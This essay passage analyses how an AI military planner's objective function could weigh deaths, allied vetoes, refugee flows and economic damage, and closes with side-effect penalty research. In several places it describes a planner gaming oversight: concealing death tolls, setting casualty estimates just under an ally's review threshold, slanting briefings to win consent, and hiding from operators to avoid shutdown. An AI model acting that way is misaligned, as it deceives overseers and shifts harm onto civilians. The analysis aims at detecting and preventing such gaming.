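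People made these changes without an AI planner, and there is little sign that the smaller number persuaded anyone. But a planner could find such tactics faster, and it might present them as routine "communications" advice that nobody thinks to question.

### Should the penalty attach to deaths or to lost support?

The case for penalising lost support is that leaders in a democracy answer to voters, who may have good reasons to reject a war in which few soldiers die. In July, 69% of Americans thought Trump had not clearly explained the goals of the Iran war (Erickson and Lange, 2026, *Just one in three Americans back Iran war*). A penalty on 23 deaths would miss nearly all of that discontent. Lost support can also force a government to abandon an operation halfway, so that its soldiers die without achieving anything.

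The case for penalising deaths is that a soldier's life has the same value whether or not the public hears about the death. Suppose that Plan A, the heavy bombing in the invented operation, would kill 20 of the government's own soldiers. Plan B would kill 80, because its precise strikes take longer and need troops on the ground to identify targets. Under Mueller's rule, the extra 60 deaths would lower the government's support by 9 points if the war had just begun, but by only 0.2 points if 2,000 soldiers had already died. A planner that penalised lost support would therefore give each death less weight as deaths accumulated.

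It makes more sense to penalise deaths directly and count lost support only where it affects the chance of success. If voters would force the government to stop Plan B after six months, the forecast should reflect that. The planner would still gain from hiding deaths from voters, just as it could from hiding them from an ally. To remove that advantage, staff could make it forecast support as if the public learned of every death the next day. They should also count contractors' deaths, or the planner could replace soldiers with people whose deaths voters barely notice.

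A penalty on soldiers' deaths can also shift risk to foreign civilians. Plan A would save 60 soldiers compared with Plan B but kill 2,400 more civilians, or 40 for each soldier saved. Under the earlier penalty on civilian deaths, Plan B scores higher unless the planner treats one soldier's death as worse than about 23 civilian deaths.

Many voters might accept that rate, judging by the Americans who told Sagan and Valentino that they would bomb an Iranian city to spare their own troops, but others would not. *How Americans View the Iran War* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2026) reports that Americans are reluctant to risk ground troops in Iran but also troubled by moves that would kill more Iranian civilians. A government can reasonably argue that it owes something extra to the soldiers it sends to fight, but it would struggle to justify a rate of 23 to one. A planner that penalises only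 its own side's deaths would exceed even that rate, because it would accept any number of civilian deaths to save one soldier.

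## What does it cost to overrule an ally?

Allied governments have their own voters, who may care more about foreign civilians than the leading power's voters do, or less about winning. Unlike a bereaved family, an ally can also close its bases, ground its aircraft or block the next stage of a war. A planner that ignores an ally can therefore lose support it needs, although its score may leave out much of the damage.

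### Who approved the targets over Kosovo?

On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the violence in Kosovo. The alliance expected the bombing to take about two days and approved around 50 targets in advance, none of them in downtown Belgrade, according to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001). The war lasted 78 days, and NATO flew more than 38,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft).

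Governments could stop a strike in several ways. NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 19 members could block a whole class of targets, even if it took no part in the bombing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* counts 13 members that sent aircraft, so six did not. The plan had three phases, and the members had authorised only the first when the bombing started.

The larger allies also reviewed targets one by one. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, describes the process in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*. He could attack tanks and other mobile targets as he chose, but leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin decided whether he could attack fixed ones such as bridges. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 needed approval from someone above him, which often took another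 two weeks. More than 150 were still unapproved when the war ended. Late in the campaign, he gained authority to approve strikes on fixed targets if the strikes were likely to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

Each day Short sent out a list of which aircraft would strike which targets, and governments checked the targets assigned to their own pilots. If a government refused in time, he gave the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law, but if the aircraft were already in the air, he cancelled the strike. Britain also had a say over the targets of American aircraft based on its soil. France claimed a wider veto and said that no country's aircraft could hit the "Rock-and-roll Bridge" in Belgrade. It also resisted strikes in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics, whose government opposed Milosevic.

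The United States planned strikes by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles outside this system, through separate American channels. Allies could hardly veto these missions if they did not know about them, and the French defence ministry complained about the separate channels after the war.

### Did the vetoes prolong the war?

Short wanted to put pressure on Milosevic and the people around him as fast as possible, and resented that a country supplying less than a tenth of the effort could forbid the United States to bomb a target. According to the Hoover Institution, an unnamed general recalled Instant Thunder, the original air plan for the 1991 Gulf War, and called the Kosovo campaign "more like Constant Drizzle".

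After two F-16s destroyed a bridge near the city of Nis on a market day, with about twenty civilians on or near it, NATO's leaders allowed attacks on bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. This restriction particularly angered Short. He objected that Yugoslav forces could use the bridges safely for the other 19 hours and would know exactly when to expect his pilots.

Some senior US officials told GAO that the campaign had lasted two to three times longer than it would have without such concerns. If they were right, it could have ended in 26 to 39 days, sparing Kosovo several weeks of killing and expulsions. Some officials also thought the slow start led to more damage overall, so a veto meant to protect civilians may have exposed other civilians to a longer war. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, which summarises a study by Benjamin Lambeth, calls the campaign a "suboptimal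 use of air power". Lambeth blamed a range of strategic and operational failings for prolonging it, so the vetoes can't explain the whole delay.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander and Short's superior, replied that no target mattered more than keeping the allies together. He argued that Milosevic had hoped to outlast the alliance and gave in when it stayed united. GAO gives Clark some support, noting that the members stayed united, "perhaps because of" the restrictions that its military witnesses disliked.

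The estimates of a shorter war can't be tested, and they come from American officers whose own plans the politicians had rejected. Milosevic also had other reasons to settle, including waning Russian support and growing talk of a ground invasion. But the main weakness in Short's case is that the fast campaign he wanted may never have been politically possible. Some senior officials doubted that the bombing would have begun at all if certain members had expected it to take almost three months, and those members would probably have balked at a massive attack on Belgrade too. In another study of the war, RAND found that alliance politics both made the operation possible and constrained it.

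Short also said that America's only national interest in the war was NATO's continuation "in some successful form". By that standard, a quick victory that split the alliance would have been a failure. An AI planner told only to end the violence in Kosovo would not have counted such a split as a failure, and it might have recommended Short's plan for the same reasons he did.

### National restrictions in Afghanistan

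In Afghanistan, NATO members mostly restricted what their own soldiers could do, through rules known as national caveats. Germany kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north. Other governments restricted fighting at night or required a call to the capital before certain missions. At the 2006 Riga summit, members agreed to help one another in emergencies, but many caveats remained.

A caveat hampers the coalition less than a Kosovo-style veto because other countries can still carry out the mission, but it shifts the danger to them. American, British, Canadian, Danish and Dutch troops did much of the hardest fighting in southern Afghanistan, and in 2008 Canada threatened to leave Kandahar unless another ally sent about 1,000 soldiers to help. *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), by David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, traces many of the differences in countries' caveats to domestic politics.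 Coalition governments tended to impose tighter restrictions than presidents or single-party governments did. A planner could therefore see an ally's limits change after an election even if nothing changes on the battlefield.

### Bases in the 2026 Iran war

Britain refused an American request to use its bases for the opening attack on Iran, citing international law. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted a second request, according to The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026). It covered strikes on Iranian missile depots and launchers, which the UK government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026) called a "specific and limited defensive purpose". On 20 March, ministers widened the permission to include missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

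The limit may be hard to apply. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that the same Iranian missile sites may threaten both the Gulf states, which Britain wanted to protect, and American forces, whose defence its permission did not cover. Under the limit, an American pilot could not strike a launcher that threatened only American forces.

It is also unclear whether Britain can check that its condition is met. In 1999, according to Short, American bombers at RAF Fairford needed British approval for their targets. Eighteen American bombers arrived at the same base in March 2026, but the Ministry of Defence would not tell journalists whether it could approve their targets, according to Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the war, thinks British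 officers probably could not veto an American mission. It also argues that "defensive" flights from Fairford free other bases for offensive ones. If so, a planner could comply with the wording of Britain's condition and still gain much of what Britain meant to refuse.

Spain was firmer. It refused to let the United States use two joint bases for the war, and on 30 March it closed its airspace to American aircraft taking part, as El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026) reported. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that 500 American aircraft had used Italian bases for the offensive, but Italy denied this, according to EFE's *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra* (2026). A planner that learned from this record could not determine whether Italy had agreed.

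These refusals did not stop the war, but overruling the allies may do more harm later. *Hegseth attacks NATO allies and announces a review of US forces* (Cook, 2026) reported that in June Pete Hegseth called the refusals "shameful" and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. The review would assess whether the United States has full access to bases and airspace when it needs them, and Hegseth said some countries would fail. Allies feared that it would punish those that had not supported the war, according to *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* (Stewart, 2026). By September the options included withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of about 80,000 troops, according to an NBC report cited in *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (Großwald, 2026). Hegseth had other reasons for the review, above all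 his demand that Europe take charge of its own defence, so the Iran war can't account for all of these possible cuts.

### When the bases decide the result

In the first version of the invented operation, the ally's bases made little difference, and Plan A's 0.90 chance of success already allowed for the risk of losing them. Suppose instead that the bases are essential. The chances in the table now hold only if the ally stays, and any plan's chance of success drops to 0.40 if it leaves:

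Plan A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

Plan B: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76

Plan B now wins on the stated aim alone, with no penalty for civilian deaths or anything else. It would win as long as the chance of success without the bases was below 0.675. A government whose operation depends this heavily on an ally gets some restraint from its planner without having to specify it.

However, hiding the death toll could undo this restraint. If concealment cut Plan A's risk of losing the ally from 0.5 to 0.25, Plan A would score 0.775 and return to first place.

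The calculation also leaves out anything that happens after the operation ends, so later consequences wouldn't lower either plan's score. An ally might keep its bases open until the rocket fire ends, then refuse to renew the lease or decide to stay out of the next war. The stronger country might punish the ally by withdrawing troops, which could make both countries less safe.

Some objections are never voiced. Suppose an ally objects to ten strikes in one month and the leading power carries out all ten anyway. The next month the ally objects to only two, because it sees no point in objecting to the others. A planner that measured alliance strain by counting objections would conclude that relations had improved. During the Kosovo war, some NATO governments had doubts about the bombing, but none wanted to be the first to break ranks. Several Middle Eastern countries tried to talk the United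 States out of attacking Iran, according to Chatham House. Because they failed, they may not try next time.

### A cost, a veto or a consultation

The simplest way to include an ally in an objective function is as a penalty. In the first version of the example, where the bases hardly matter, the planner could subtract a fixed amount multiplied by the chance that the ally leaves. Plan B would beat Plan A if that amount were more than 0.25, which treats losing the ally as worse than a 25-point drop in the chance of success. The penalty can cover damage that lasts beyond the operation, but it lets the planner offend the ally whenever the military gain is large enough. Because the penalty depends on whether the ally leaves, the planner can also reduce it by making departure difficult. For example, it could recommend stationing the ally's troops where they would be in danger without American air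 cover. The score would improve because the ally would stay, even if it resented the arrangement.

A veto prevents that kind of trade, because the planner must discard any plan that the ally blocks. If each of 19 governments independently blocked just 5% of targets, only about 38% would survive (0.95^19). Real governments often object to the same targets, so more would get through, but even a few vetoes can leave a commander with a list that makes little military sense. In Kosovo, planners submitted several targets that together would have shut down an oil refinery, but they got approval for only some of them, and the refinery kept working.

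A planner could also get around a veto by keeping strikes just below the threshold for review. If an ally reviews every strike expected to cause 20 or more civilian casualties, the planner could propose 150 strikes with an estimate of 19 each, and the ally would review none of them. It could also split a large attack into small ones, or assign a disputed target to a country with looser rules. Short reassigned disputed targets openly and with good reason, since he had a war to run and the other country was free to refuse. If a planner did this thousands of times, the cautious ally could veto little beyond the use of its own aircraft.

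Consultation means showing the ally a plan, hearing its objections and revising the plan before anyone decides. This can reveal concerns that no formula includes, such as a coalition partner who would quit the government over a particular target. But a planner that drafts the briefing can influence the ally's answer. It could show Plan B beside two much worse options, leave out alarming forecasts, or ask so late that refusing would strand troops already on the move. It could also reword a rejected request until the ally accepts it. Britain's change of mind in March doesn't prove that this happened, because Iran had attacked Britain's partners in the Gulf between the two requests and the second was narrower. A planner that learned only from the two answers might still conclude that calling a request "defensive" gets access to bases.

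Consultation is also slow. Two weeks per target was a burden in 1999 and would be impossible for a system that proposes options within seconds. To save time, Short suggested that political leaders approve whole categories of targets, such as power grids or command centres, and list the individual sites they wanted left alone. This arrangement suits an AI planner quite well, because allies could settle the categories before the operation and the software could check every proposal against the list. However, the ally would have to think of the sensitive sites in advance and would need a way to add to the list once the bombing had begun.

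An ally should have a veto over the use of its own bases, airspace and forces, since it has the right to refuse them. For the rest of the campaign, consulting allies on categories seems better than allowing 19 separate vetoes, provided that officers, not the planner, decide what each ally sees. The planner still needs a separate penalty for lasting damage to the alliance, or it will ignore every objection short of a veto.

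An ally could also check whether a planner is working around the ally's limits. If the ally reviews strikes with 20 or more expected casualties, it can ask how many of the planner's proposals have estimates of 17, 18 or 19. A cluster just below 20 might be innocent, because a planner that switched to a smaller bomb to cut an estimate from 25 to 19 has done what the ally wanted. But if the bombs and timing are unchanged and only the estimates have fallen, the ally has good reason to ask for the full list of proposals.

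## Can refugee flows and economic damage be forecast before an operation?

A country next to a war may have to house refugees, but it usually lacks the leverage of an ally, which can close its bases. A country that imports its oil may pay for a war it had no part in. Like a penalty on civilian deaths, a penalty on these harms would depend on a forecast. The table for the invented operation gives 400,000 displaced people under Plan A and 100,000 under Plan B. A real staff would have to get such numbers from a model, and researchers have built most existing models to help aid agencies, not to compare plans of attack.

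### Where people go

Flee is an agent-based model, which means that it simulates each refugee separately and lets the overall pattern emerge from their movements. Suleimenova, Bell and Groen (2017), in *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations*, describe how it works. The program represents a country as a network of towns, conflict zones and camps joined by roads, and repeats three steps for each simulated day:

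1. It adds that day's new refugees, placing more of them in conflict zones with larger populations.
2. It decides who moves. Everyone in a conflict zone leaves. A refugee in another town has a 30% chance of moving on, and one in a camp has a chance of one in a thousand.
3. It picks a road at random for each refugee who moves, favouring short roads to attractive places.

weight of a road = attractiveness of the destination / length in kilometres

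In the model, places abroad have an attractiveness of 2, other places in the home country 1, and conflict zones 0.25. Each destination's weight is its attractiveness divided by its distance. If a family can walk 50 kilometres to another town or 200 kilometres to a camp across the border, the weights are 0.02 and 0.01, so the family goes to the town two times in three. The researchers chose the attractiveness values by intuition and did not adjust them to fit the data.

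Researchers tested Flee, a simulation of refugee movement, on conflicts in Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali, using registrations from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. After the first 12 days, the model correctly predicted the destinations of at least 75% of refugees. It was also more accurate than simple methods such as assuming that each camp would keep its early share of arrivals. Forecasts for single camps were sometimes much worse, and at one point the forecast for Abala, a camp in Niger, was about 60% too high.

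However, Flee doesn't predict how many people will flee. Suleimenova and colleagues supplied the total from UNHCR's records, along with the dates when borders closed. If staff assumed that Plan A would drive out 400,000 people, they could use Flee to estimate which camps would fill first, but not to check the 400,000 figure.

A simpler model may predict where refugees go more accurately than simulating individuals does. *Markov Chain Models of Refugee Migration Data* (2019) describes one that uses fixed probabilities of moving from one place to the next. In a direct comparison, its long-term error was 24% lower than Flee's. Agent-based models are still useful for testing different conditions, such as a closed border, though *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (2022) warns that they are hard to validate. An army could also run such tests to work out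 how to keep refugees off the roads it needs, which would help its operation whether or not it helped the refugees.

### How many people leave

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid agency, tries to predict the total number of people from a country who will be living in displacement one to three years ahead. Its statistical model, Foresight, uses 148 indicators of the country's economy, violence, government, environment and society. The model combines two sets of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and was trained on data going back to 1995.

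The Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) reports an average error of 19% over 188 forecasts. Half were within 10% of the true figure, and about 60% were too low.

Those errors are small partly because most people displaced this year will still be displaced next year. Suppose a million people have already fled a country, the model predicts no change, and another 200,000 flee. The forecast is only 17% below the true total, but it has missed all the new refugees. A planner needs to know about the new refugees, since its plan can't have caused the earlier displacement.

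Foresight also predicts unprecedented events poorly. Its forecasts for Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 did not account for the Russian invasion because they were based on older data. Its latest forecast leaves out people fleeing the current war in the Middle East, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026).

Adding a forecast of the fighting itself could help. *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events* points out that earlier agent-based models took future battles from experts' descriptions or generated them at random. VIEWS, a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflicts month by month, up to three years ahead. But it bases its predictions on past patterns of conflict, which don't include a government's plans for a surprise attack.

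### Forecasting the effect of a choice

Forecasting how a crisis will continue is easier than forecasting what an operation would add to it. The second task requires comparing the future with the operation to the future without it, and only one of them will happen. Few displacement models attempt this. The Foresight model can assess hypothetical scenarios, according to Migration Data Portal's *Foresight*, so staff could enter a higher death toll and see how much the forecast rises. The result would reflect how violence and flight were correlated in past wars. It would be wrong if people in those wars had fled for another reason that coincided with the violence, such as hunger.

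A model that predicts displacement mainly from deaths could fail badly on Plan A2, which empties the region before the bombing starts but causes no more deaths than doing nothing. The model might forecast about 60,000 displaced people, the same as its forecast for no operation, when the plan would displace 900,000. A planner searching for a high score would therefore favor that plan.

### Kosovo and Iraq

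When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, UNHCR had prepared for about 100,000 refugees from Kosovo. Nearly half a million arrived in neighbouring areas in about two weeks, and the total later passed 850,000. Yugoslav forces drove most of them out. A model that covered only the physical damage from bombing could not have predicted this, because the number depended on how Milosevic would respond.

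Most of the refugees returned to Kosovo within weeks of the settlement in June. Perhaps 200,000 Serbs, Roma and others then left in fear of revenge. A planner that stopped counting refugees when NATO achieved its aim would have missed them.

In Iraq, the early forecasts erred in the other direction. Before the 2003 invasion, UNHCR planned for up to 600,000 refugees, but very few people crossed the borders during the fighting. The large exodus began after February 2006, when the bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra set off a wave of sectarian killing. By 2007, UNHCR estimated that about two million Iraqis were living abroad and more than two million had left home for other parts of Iraq. Some of them had fled under Saddam Hussein, and the host governments' counts were probably too high, but the displacement was still far larger than aid agencies had prepared for.

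A planner that checked its Iraq forecasts after a year would have wrongly concluded that its model greatly exaggerated displacement. It would have lowered its forecasts for the next war just before the main exodus from Iraq began.

### The price of the Iraq War

In *Iraq* (2002), an essay for the New York Review of Books, the economist William Nordhaus complained that the Bush administration had produced no official estimate of the cost of a war in Iraq by late 2002. Individual officials did give figures. The president's economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, suggested $100 billion to $200 billion that September, and the budget director later spoke of $50 billion to $60 billion.

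In *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq* (2002), Nordhaus found that countries had consistently underestimated what their past wars would cost. He made his own estimates of the cost of such a war over the following decade, under two scenarios. Global Policy Forum lists his amounts for each kind of spending. The figures below for oil and the wider economy are his totals minus those amounts.

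| Cost to the United States, in billions of dollars | Short, successful war | Long war and difficult occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 50 | 140 |
| Occupation and peacekeeping | 75 | 500 |
| Reconstruction | 30 | 105 |
| Humanitarian aid | 1 | 10 |
| Oil and the wider economy | −57 | 1,169 |
| Total | 99 | 1,924 |

The negative number represents a gain, mainly because a quick victory might have made oil cheaper. Nordhaus's high total is about 19 times his low one. The study that included his estimates called everything except the direct military costs "informed conjecture".

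By 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion for the war, according to its research service. That is somewhat more than the $755 billion of government spending in Nordhaus's bad scenario. In 2008 Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the full cost at $3 trillion by adding items such as veterans' care, interest on debt and the effect of higher oil prices. Their total is much more open to dispute, since many things besides the war affected the price of oil.

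Nordhaus did better than the officials because he treated a long occupation as a serious possibility, although he couldn't predict whether one would happen. A planner that used only the midpoint of his range, about $1 trillion, would have missed his most useful warning, that the cost depended mostly on what happened after the victory. His totals cover only costs to the United States, so they leave out the losses of Iraqis and of neighbouring countries. They also don't subtract what continuing to contain Iraq would have cost.

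### Losses where the war is fought, and beyond

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 countries over 150 years to estimate what wars cost other countries. In the country where the fighting takes place, a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10% and a rise in consumer prices of about 20%. Countries that trade heavily with it or share a border with it also tend to suffer, even if they take no part in the war. One reason is that a country with ruined factories and ports cannot supply its trading partners or buy much from them.

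These estimates changed considerably between versions of the research. In an early version, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) estimated an output loss of 30% for large wars between states, and a loss of more than 10% over five years in neighbouring countries. In September 2024, Federle and colleagues estimated a 20% loss for the country where the war was fought. The versions don't all describe wars of the same size, so the later figures don't simply correct the earlier ones. But a planner that relied on one number from this research could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

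A more basic problem is that an average over past wars doesn't distinguish between plans. If the planner subtracts the same average damage from the scores of Plan A and Plan B, their order stays the same. To change the ranking, it needs an estimate of how much more damage Plan A would do, for instance by destroying a port that Plan B would leave standing. Engineers could estimate the repair bill fairly well. The lost trade is harder, because it depends on whether ships can use another port and how soon their insurers will let them return.

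### Displacement in the 2026 Iran war

A few days after the war with Iran began, the European Union's asylum agency published a report that it had largely drafted beforehand. According to The Journal (2026), the agency warned that if 10% of Iran's 90 million people fled, the movement would rival the largest refugee flows of recent decades. The agency called this scenario "highly speculative".

Many Iranians did leave their homes. In mid-March UNHCR estimated that 600,000 to one million households, or up to 3.2 million people, had moved within Iran. Dawn's *War displaces up to 3.2m Iranians internally* (2026) reported that UNHCR expected the number to keep rising, but the agency's maximum estimate was the same in April. UNHCR (2026) reported that everyone who had moved temporarily within Iran had returned by 7 July.

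Few Iranians sought refuge abroad. They lodged only about 800 asylum applications in the EU and associated countries in March, EUAA (2026) reported. UNHCR counted 636,400 crossings by Iranians into neighbouring countries from the start of the war to the end of October, but also 534,800 crossings back by late September. Many of the travellers were on holiday, visiting relatives or catching flights.

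Larger movements took place elsewhere in the region. In April more than 1.05 million people were displaced within Lebanon, according to UNHCR (2026), and 304,520 were still displaced at the end of October. Another 379,500 Lebanese had crossed into Syria. More than 1.2 million Syrians had returned to Syria, though only 243,163 said they meant to stay for good, and some were already planning to return before the war. About 1.1 million Afghans had gone back to Afghanistan, but that figure includes deportations, and nobody knows how many would have returned without the war.

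A planner that had forecast only how many Iranians would cross a border would have missed most of this. It would also need to estimate how long people stay away. If 3.2 million people leave home for three months, they lose a total of 800,000 years at home, while 400,000 people who stay away for five years lose two million. A penalty on the number of displaced people would be eight times larger in the first case, although many governments would think the second was worse.

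### Oil and growth in the 2026 Iran war

Economic forecasters had better data than those who predicted displacement, and they updated their figures several times:

| Forecast for 2026 | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth (IMF) | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average oil price (IMF) | – | $82 | $96 |
| Growth in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan (World Bank) | 3.6% | 1.8%, without Iran | −2.1% |

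The IMF's April forecast of world growth looks accurate because two errors cancelled out. The Business Standard's *IMF cuts growth outlook, warns of potential global recession* (2026) explains that the IMF forecast 3.1% growth by assuming a short war, and expected a near-recession if the war worsened and oil stayed above $100 through 2027. The war went on and oil cost more than the April forecast assumed, but Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that investment in AI offset the damage. A planner that learned from the growth figures alone might conclude that a long war does the world economy no more harm than a short one.

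The war's effect on growth is also hard to measure. The IMF was about to raise its forecast to 3.4% when the war broke out, its chief economist said in Daily Sabah's *IMF lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1% on Mideast war risks* (2026). Subtracting the October forecast gives a loss of 0.3 points. But the IMF planned that increase before it knew how strong AI investment would be. If that investment would have happened even without the war, peacetime growth might have been well above 3.4%, and the loss would be larger.

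The forecasts for the region show much more damage than the world figure. The World Bank expects the Gulf economies to shrink by 4.3% this year (The Jerusalem Post, *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war*, 2026). Its regional forecast went from growth of 3.6% in January to a contraction of 2.1% in October (EconoTimes, *World Bank forecasts regional contraction as conflict cuts oil output*, 2026). The forecast for Qatar, which could no longer export much of its gas, went from growth of 5.3% in January to a contraction of 5.7% in April (MEED, 2026).

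The country under attack is the hardest to forecast. In June the World Bank (2026) left Iran out of its regional outlook because of "exceptionally high uncertainty". Before the war, the Bank had expected Iran's economy to shrink by 2.8% in 2026, according to Reuters' *World Bank raises MENA growth outlook for 2025, warns on Iran slump* (2025), so any decline can't be attributed entirely to the war. A planner that treated a missing forecast as zero would count no economic damage to Iran, even though the war was certain to cause some.

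*Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, stood at about $95 a barrel on 2 December, just after several tankers had struck mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Even so, Gulf oil exports in November were above 80% of their prewar level. The IMF's October forecasts assume that oil and gas shipments through the strait will resume by March, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (ABC News, 2026). If shipments don't resume by then, the IMF's forecasts for next year will be too optimistic.

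### What forecast errors do to a penalty

If a forecast gives only the most likely result, it leaves out rare disasters. Imagine that planners in March 1999 had thought there was a 90% chance of 100,000 refugees from Kosovo and a 10% chance of 850,000. The most likely number would have been 100,000, but the average is:

0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 850,000 = 175,000

Under the earlier penalty of 0.02 for every 100,000 displaced people, the plan would lose 0.02 points if the penalty used the most likely number of displaced people and 0.035 if it used the average. If the plan's chance of success were three percentage points, or 0.03, higher than that of a plan that displaced nobody, it would win with the smaller penalty but not with the larger one.

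A penalty based on the average number of refugees doesn't show how much higher the actual number could be. A plan certain to produce 175,000 refugees would get the same penalty as one that produces 175,000 on average, although aid agencies could prepare for the certain number in advance. An agency that set up 175,000 places for the Kosovo refugees would have been 675,000 short in the bad case. Leaders therefore need to see the worst plausible outcomes alongside the average.

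Errors also do more harm when the planner compares many plans, because it tends to pick one whose costs the model underestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even if the forecasts are right on average.

Suppose that the planner penalises both deaths and displacement, so Plan B scores 0.72. It then finds some new plans, each of which has a 0.82 chance of success and would cause 600 deaths and displace 300,000 people. Their true score is slightly worse than Plan B's:

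0.82 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.70

But the planner doesn't know the true displacement. For each new plan, its model is equally likely to predict 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 displaced people. A plan with the lowest forecast appears to score 0.74, so it beats Plan B. The chance that at least one of them does so rises quickly with the number of new plans:

| New plans compared | Chance that the planner wrongly prefers one to Plan B |
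|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 98% |

With ten new plans, the planner will almost certainly recommend one that displaces three times as many people as Plan B, even though it is forecast to displace the same 100,000. A planner that searched millions of plans could find some with much larger forecast errors.

The example assumes that the errors are independent. If the model made the same error for all the new plans, the chance of a wrong choice would stay at 33% however many there were. Real errors are probably partly correlated, since similar plans would share some of them. Unusual plans may be the most dangerous, because the model was trained on few wars like them and its errors are likely to be larger.

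Staff can correct for part of this by moving each forecast towards the average for similar plans, and further if the model has forecast poorly in the past. In the example, they would raise a forecast of 100,000 towards 300,000, and Plan B would again rank first if they raised it above 200,000. This correction requires a record of similar operations, which staff rarely have for displacement caused by a chosen plan.

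They can also have a second model forecast the winning plan's costs before anyone approves it. If the second model's errors were independent but just as large, it would predict at least 300,000 displaced people two times in three, which would be enough to expose the mistake. The two models would need different data and assumptions, because a second model that also used deaths to predict displacement would make the same mistake about Plan A2.

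## How does a side-effect penalty work?

The penalties on deaths and displacement in the invented operation cover only harms that staff had already thought of. To catch the rest, some AI safety researchers have tried charging a machine for change as such:

score = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

For an AI planner, the task reward is the chance of achieving the stated aim. The planner compares a plan's results with a baseline state of the world, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The deviation measure gives the distance between the results and the baseline, and λ is the penalty weight.

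Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the idea with two examples. One robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase or the eggs is irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken to complete the task. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

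A penalty can keep the first robot from breaking the vase and still let the second break eggs for an omelette, without anyone telling either robot about vases or eggs. Suppose each task earns 10 points, walking around the vase subtracts 1, and breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 3. With λ at 1, the first robot scores 7 if it breaks the vase and 9 if it walks around, so it walks around. The second scores 7 for making the omelette and 0 for doing nothing, so it breaks the eggs.

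### Three ways to measure change

The simplest deviation measure penalizes the machine if it can no longer get back to the baseline. But it gives the maximum penalty as soon as anything irreversible happens, so the machine gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. In a war, the first civilian death would bring the full penalty, and the next 2,999 would not increase it.

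Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the world could be in and asks how much harder each has become to reach:

deviation = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the machine can get from state x to state s. If the shortest route takes n steps, R is a number just below 1, such as 0.99, raised to the power n. If there is no route, R is zero. Using 0.99, if a state was 10 steps away and is now 20 steps away, its reachability has dropped from about 0.904 to 0.818, a loss of 0.086. If it is now out of reach, the loss is the full 0.904. The deviation is the average loss over all states, so breaking a hundred vases produces a larger deviation than breaking one.

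Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the machine a set of auxiliary aims in addition to its task. It doesn't have to pursue them, but it pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

deviation = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the value the machine could attain on auxiliary aim i if it took the action and then did its best on that aim. Qᵢ(nothing) is the value it could attain if it did nothing first. The aims can be random. Breaking a vase hinders every aim that involves the vase, so a machine that keeps many random aims attainable will often keep the ones people care about attainable too.

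This formula also penalizes improvements. Turner and colleagues included this counterintuitive penalty because people must be able to correct the machine. A machine about to be switched off can achieve more of almost any goal by hiding from its operators, and if the formula penalized only losses, the machine could hide without penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason why side effects matter: people may want other things done later in the same place. A broken vase can't hold flowers tomorrow. They therefore give the machine a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. In a world without randomness, the bonus is:

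bonus = β × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, mᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that people will want task i next, nᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and mᵢ is the number it would take from the baseline. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Because the formula uses the larger of nᵢ and mᵢ, the machine gains nothing by making a task easier than it would be from the baseline. In such a world, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main advance is a clearer reason for the penalty.

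### Results in gridworlds

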